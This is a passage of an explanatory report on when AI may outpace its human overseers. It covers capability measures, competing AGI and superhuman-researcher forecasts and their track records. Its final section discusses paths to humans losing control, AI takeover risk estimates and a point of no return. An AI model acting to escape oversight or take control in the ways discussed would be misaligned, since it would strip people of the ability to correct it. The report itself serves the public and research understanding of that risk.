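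No table converts loss into working hours or into tasks that people can no longer check. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, nevertheless proposes that companies protect oversight by agreeing on limits for loss and other measures, and not crossing each limit until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. A company that reached the limit would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

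### Cheaper work and harder problems

An AI system can outpace its overseers without becoming more capable if it becomes cheap enough to use much more. If the price of work of a given quality fell by half, a firm with a fixed budget could buy twice as much, but its reviewers would still read at the same speed. The gap between how much work the system produces and how much people can review would grow, though the work would be no harder to understand.

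Mathematics gives better evidence about understanding because AI has solved mathematical problems that human experts had not, such as the one about fluid flow that Genewein and colleagues mention.

In formal theorem proving, AI already outperforms nearly everyone who might oversee it. But overseers need to understand less of the work there than in any other field, because a simple program can check a formal proof.

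### Inconsistent and uneven ability

A model with a high test score may not repeat its successes reliably. Suppose a model answers 97% of questions correctly on a single try. If it always fails the same 3% and never the others, it will score 97% every time the questions are repeated. But if it has an independent 3% chance of failing each question on each try, it will get a given question right five times in a row only 86% of the time (0.97⁵). GPT-5's mixed results on a third of the tasks near its horizon show that at least some failures are intermittent, so an overseer who sees an agent succeed once can't assume it will succeed at the same task again.

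AI ability also varies between kinds of work, partly because of training. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can score the result immediately, as in mathematics and much of programming. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress accelerated on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent training had not focused on those conditions.

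METR found a similar divide when it added tasks that require judgement to its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Two tasks are too few to show that judgement in general is lagging, but both are close to what an overseer of AI research does.

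### Why there is no single date

A date for when AI "surpasses its overseers" has to specify the task. METR has found that time horizons grow exponentially at similar rates in several fields but differ greatly in length, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A field whose horizon is a hundredth of software's is 6.6 doublings behind. If horizons in both fields double every 3.6 months, that field reaches any given horizon two years after software does. If they double every 196.5 days, the lag is about three and a half years. Horizons might also grow more slowly in fields that depend on skills that are hard to score.

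On present evidence, AI tends to surpass people first at tasks whose results are easy to check, so overseers have more time than the most impressive results suggest. But real jobs combine these tasks with ones that are harder to check. An agent that builds a payment system may write code faster than its reviewer can read it, use cryptography she does not understand, and still misjudge which errors customers will tolerate. She can judge what customers will tolerate better than the agent can, but she first has to find where in the code the agent made that decision.

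## Forecasts of when AI will surpass people

Forecasters have to specify the task at which AI will surpass people, and their dates differ partly because they choose different tasks. An AI that could replace the research staff of an AI company might still be a poor divorce lawyer, and one that was better than nine lawyers in ten might still be worse than the best.

### Three milestones

The AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach two milestones. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a *superhuman AI researcher* as roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Such a system needn't be good at anything except AI research. *Top-expert-dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which makes it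 close to superintelligence.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports forecasts from a large panel, defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The benchmark is how well people did those tasks in 2025. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

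Because the definition includes the word "every", AI that outperformed nearly all doctors, lawyers and engineers but not diplomats would not count as AGI. A system that did all these jobs at ten times the cost of staff would not count either, although its overseers would already have trouble following its work.

### Who expects what

The institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2047.

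If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 assuming it does, its overall chance of arriving by 2050 is only 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. Medians from a whole panel don't combine exactly like this, but a median date that didn't assume AGI arrives this century would certainly be later than 2050.

The AI Futures Project's update of 10 November 2026 gives much earlier dates. All six forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

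The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues against building superintelligence with current methods, gives no percentages. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024, last revised in December 2025) does not rule out AI more capable than any human within "the next year or two". MIRI would be "moderately surprised" if such AI were still two decades away. This forecast honestly expresses great uncertainty, but it is hard to score because arrival in either 2027 or 2040 would fit.

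Informed people's forecasts differ widely. Paul Christiano, who described the two routes to failure in 2019 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. He was speaking as a private citizen in an interview with Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, gives around a 20% chance that AI more competent than any human expert will arrive before 2029, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

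Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) compares the company's staff with US adults, polled in August. Among staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they differ mostly in how fast they expect it to improve. A Nobel-level discovery is a much narrower milestone than surpassing people in general, since AI would only need to reach that level in one field.

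| Milestone | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the best AI researchers | AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Model, trends and judgement | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | Panel experts | April–May 2026 | Survey | 80% this century; if so, median 2050 |
| Same | Panel superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Survey | 80% this century; if so, median 2047 |
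| Beats top experts at virtually everything | AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Model, trends and judgement | 35–65% before 2028 |
| More competent than any human expert | Erdil | November 2026 | Judgement | About 20% before 2029 |
| More capable than any human | MIRI | December 2025 | Judgement | Possible in one or two years, surprising if two decades away |
| Superhuman AI | Sentinel | November 2026 | Group judgement | About 2028 |
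| Superintelligence | Christiano | November 2026 | Judgement | One in three within a year, without a slowdown |
| Capable of a Nobel-level discovery | Anthropic staff | August 2026 | Survey | 91% expect it by 2030 |
| Same | US adults | August 2026 | Survey | 39% expect it by 2030 |

The largest gap in the table is probably mostly a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Definitions do not explain it. AI that beat top experts at virtually everything would also beat 90th-percentile professionals at almost all office work, so the panel should expect its milestone sooner, but its median is about two decades later. The panel's conditions on cost and availability could account for some of the gap. So could timing, because the panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results and before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

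### How the AI Futures model turns trends into dates

The AI Futures model starts with a more modest milestone, the *automated coder*, an AI system that a leading AI company would value more than all its human software engineers. The model's main quantity is *effective compute*, which counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. The model estimates how much effective compute an automated coder needs and projects how quickly effective compute will grow, with growth speeding up as AI takes over more of the research.

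The original version used METR's time horizons to set the requirement, so someone had to decide how long a task an AI must be able to finish before it can replace engineers. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut this length from three years to one year and the assumed doubling time to about four months.

The choice of target horizon changes how many doublings remain. In a simplified calculation that assumes a current horizon of 40 hours and a working year of 2,000 hours, a one-year horizon is 5.6 doublings away and a three-year horizon is 7.2.

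| Horizon required | Doubling every 6.5 months | Doubling every 4 months | First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 37 months | 23 months | 18 months |
| 3 years | 47 months | 29 months | 21 months |

All six dates start from the same measurement, but they range from a year and a half to nearly four years away. In the last column, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so any number of doublings fits into 40 months (4/0.1) and the horizon would become infinite by then. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that people disagree strongly about whether growth accelerates like this. They also doubt that any finite horizon marks when AI can replace engineers.

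They now prefer to extrapolate *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they estimate how quickly the uplift minus 1 doubles. If AI made engineers 1.5 times as fast and the extra 0.5 doubled every six months, engineers would be nine times as fast with AI as without it after two years. This method measures something closer to the milestone, but it often relies on engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

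In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that progress at Anthropic was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. They ran their model many times with different assumptions and kept the runs that matched this figure. The median date for the superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. Runs that also had to match a lower speed-up of 1.2 in May gave later dates. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

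The February 2027 estimate deserves little trust. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November had a chance of under 4% in even the most aggressive version of the model. When something that unlikely happens, the model itself may be wrong, and filtering its runs keeps every run that matched the outcome, even if it did so for the wrong reason. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler methods depend less on the model's structure, though several of them rely on recent data from the same company.

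### How the authors of *AI 2027* changed their minds

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI that automates coding and then reaches superintelligence within a single year. The group later explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later, though many readers had taken 2027 as the date they expected. For example, someone might give 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, yet think that AGI will probably take until 2031. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing, and one co-author considered the scenario faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

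The forecast dates then moved later, before moving earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the scenario. Most of the shift came from modelling AI's effect on research more carefully, and less from new evidence. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he expected one in 2027.

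*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out that an average forecast can change because different people answer, so it is informative to follow the same person over time. This group's move to later dates in 2025 is evidence that it doesn't look only for reasons for alarm. The move also shows how uncertain its dates are, since a change of method shifted the forecast further than a year of evidence did.

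Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress during 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029.

Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, objected that the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction. The authors estimated that AI had sped up work by only 17% as much as they had predicted. One of them replied that the leading companies' revenue had since moved ahead of the scenario. In November, they estimated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario has been too fast on some measures and too slow on others, and the most recent measures are the most favourable to it.

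### How other forecasts turned out

The longest record of forecasts comes from surveys of researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 of these researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task, without help, by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date was 2060.

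The questions in the two surveys were nearly identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so new wording does not explain the change. The later survey covered six publication venues instead of two, which may explain part of it. ChatGPT also appeared between the surveys and probably changed many researchers' minds.

Researchers' forecasts were still far too late on at least one question. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Todd points out that OpenAI solved one such problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. AI then proved the Riemann hypothesis, which also carries a prize, in November. Both results came about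 28 years before the median date.

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and someone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well. Todd's own forecasts were higher than most, but some were still far too low. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

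In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, and the public predicted 3 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, already above the public's forecast and close to the experts'. Cotra also found in early March that the forecast she made in January was already much too conservative.

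The boldest predictions have a worse record. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted five settled forecasts by September, of which one came true. One of the failed forecasts was that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. An anonymous website that collects "the loudest" predictions will include many bad ones, so these five cases are weak evidence about forecasters in general, but they show that forecasts can also be far too early.

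Forecasters who underestimated test scores may still be right to expect a long wait for AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that someone can expect AI to do very well on benchmarks and still expect AGI to arrive late, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to performance in real jobs. This was one important difference between Lifland and Erdil. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. The record is therefore a good reason to move forecasts for particular skills earlier, but a weaker reason to move forecasts for the replacement of whole occupations.

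### Reasons to distrust the dates

Every group of forecasters is selected in some way. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* contrasts ordinary superforecasters with Samotsvety, a successful forecasting team that has studied AI much more closely. In 2023, Samotsvety gave about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030. Its members may know more, but people who expect AI to matter are also more likely to study it. Superforecasters avoid that bias, but they earned their reputation on events a few months or years away. Skill at predicting elections may not help with a technology without precedent.

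Many experts have also given the question little thought. Respondents to the first three surveys of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). That is a long time to spend on a questionnaire, but very little time to work out how every office job might change over a century.

One reason to discount Anthropic's staff survey is that employees of an AI company can gain financially if investors believe that AI will soon make great discoveries. But they also see models before the public does, which could make them better informed. Todd's comparison better supports adjusting their forecasts by months than by decades. Groups that want governments to slow AI down, including MIRI and the AI Futures Project, have a different reason to favor early dates, which make their proposals more urgent.

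Small changes in a question's wording can shift forecasts by decades. Grace and colleagues asked separately when machines would outperform people at every task and when all occupations would become fully automatable. Respondents gave the first a 50% chance by 2047 and the second a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close together. The 69-year gap means either that many respondents did not hold one consistent view of the future, or that "occupation" made them think of obstacles that "task" did not.

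The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question asks for the chance that more than half the panel will *agree* that AGI exists, so the answer is strictly a prediction of the panel's opinion. A footnote in the same post describes the milestone as exceeding "the top human performance", a higher standard than the 90th percentile. In a separate case, discussed under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported a forecast of what panellists would say as if it were the probability of the event, then corrected the report after readers pointed this out.

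Even when a survey question is unambiguous, the forecast date depends on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent to the researcher surveys gave only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts had to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that both steps require judgement. For example, if three people give chances of 10%, 20% and 90% for 2040, the mean is 40% and the median is 20%.

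Forecasters also revise their estimates in response to news. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single influence on their November update. Christiano also cited it, and Cotra used it for a naive extrapolation that implies superintelligence within a year. Because these forecasts rely heavily on the same report, they do not independently confirm one another, and the public cannot see the report's most informative evidence.

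Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the updates go in the right direction but that many should have come months earlier. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the default. Most of the forecasters Todd examined have been surprised in the same direction every few months, and they should start to expect more such surprises.

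### From surpassing people to losing control

The dates in the table are forecasts of when AI will surpass people, not when people will lose control. A company might build AI that outperforms top experts and keep it in a laboratory for years, or governments might allow it to advise but not decide. People could also lose control of some of their affairs to weaker systems long before those dates.

An invented calculation shows how the steps combine. Suppose somebody wants the chance that people in one country will have permanently lost control of their main institutions by 2040, and makes these guesses:

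| Step | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| AI that beats top experts at virtually everything exists by 2030 | 50% |
| If so, institutions hand it most important decisions by 2035 | 40% |
| If they do, overseers fail to notice or correct serious drift | 50% |
| If they fail, people can no longer take the decisions back by 2040 | 50% |

The chance of all four is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5%. It would rise only to 10% if the AI were certain to exist by 2030, and it would rise just as much if the AI remained uncertain but institutions were twice as likely to delegate. Evidence about adoption can therefore matter as much as evidence about capability, though there are far fewer forecasts of adoption.

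The 5% covers only one path. If there were also a 4% chance of losing control to weaker systems in the half of cases where the stronger AI does not exist by 2030, that would add 2 percentage points. Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make almost any outcome look unlikely if the calculation leaves out other paths to it. The steps are also connected, because people are more tempted to delegate to a more capable system and find it harder to check.

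A few people have forecast the loss of control itself. Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers race without precautions. A week before the interview appeared, he had called takeover a high risk within three years, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. His one in three chance of superintelligence applies if nobody slows down, while his 10% apparently reflects some caution. Dividing the 10% by the one in three gives about a 30% chance that takeover follows superintelligence, which probably understates the chance he would give in an unrestrained race.

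Mowshowitz distinguishes four dates: when AI gains a capability, when that capability affects the physical world, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome (the *point of no return*), and when everyone can see that AI is in charge. He thinks humanity could realistically pass the point of no return during 2027, though he thinks this unlikely. He accepts that people may gradually lose the ability to change course, but still finds it useful to speak of such a point.

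Dozens of current and former US officials see at least a 10% chance that humans will lose control of AI, according to a survey reported by DiMolfetta (2026) in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*. This figure doesn't indicate when they expect that to happen. Nearly half the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department.

Christiano's figure is for a takeover, which is active loss of control. None of the panels, surveys or scenarios above gives a date for a passive, gradual loss of control. Such a date is hard to forecast partly because forecasters need an event that settles who was right, and a slow loss of control may not include one. They could still forecast some of its parts, such as whether a national tax agency at the end of 2030 could return to working without AI within a month. The agency could test this every year, unlike the arrival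 of superintelligence.
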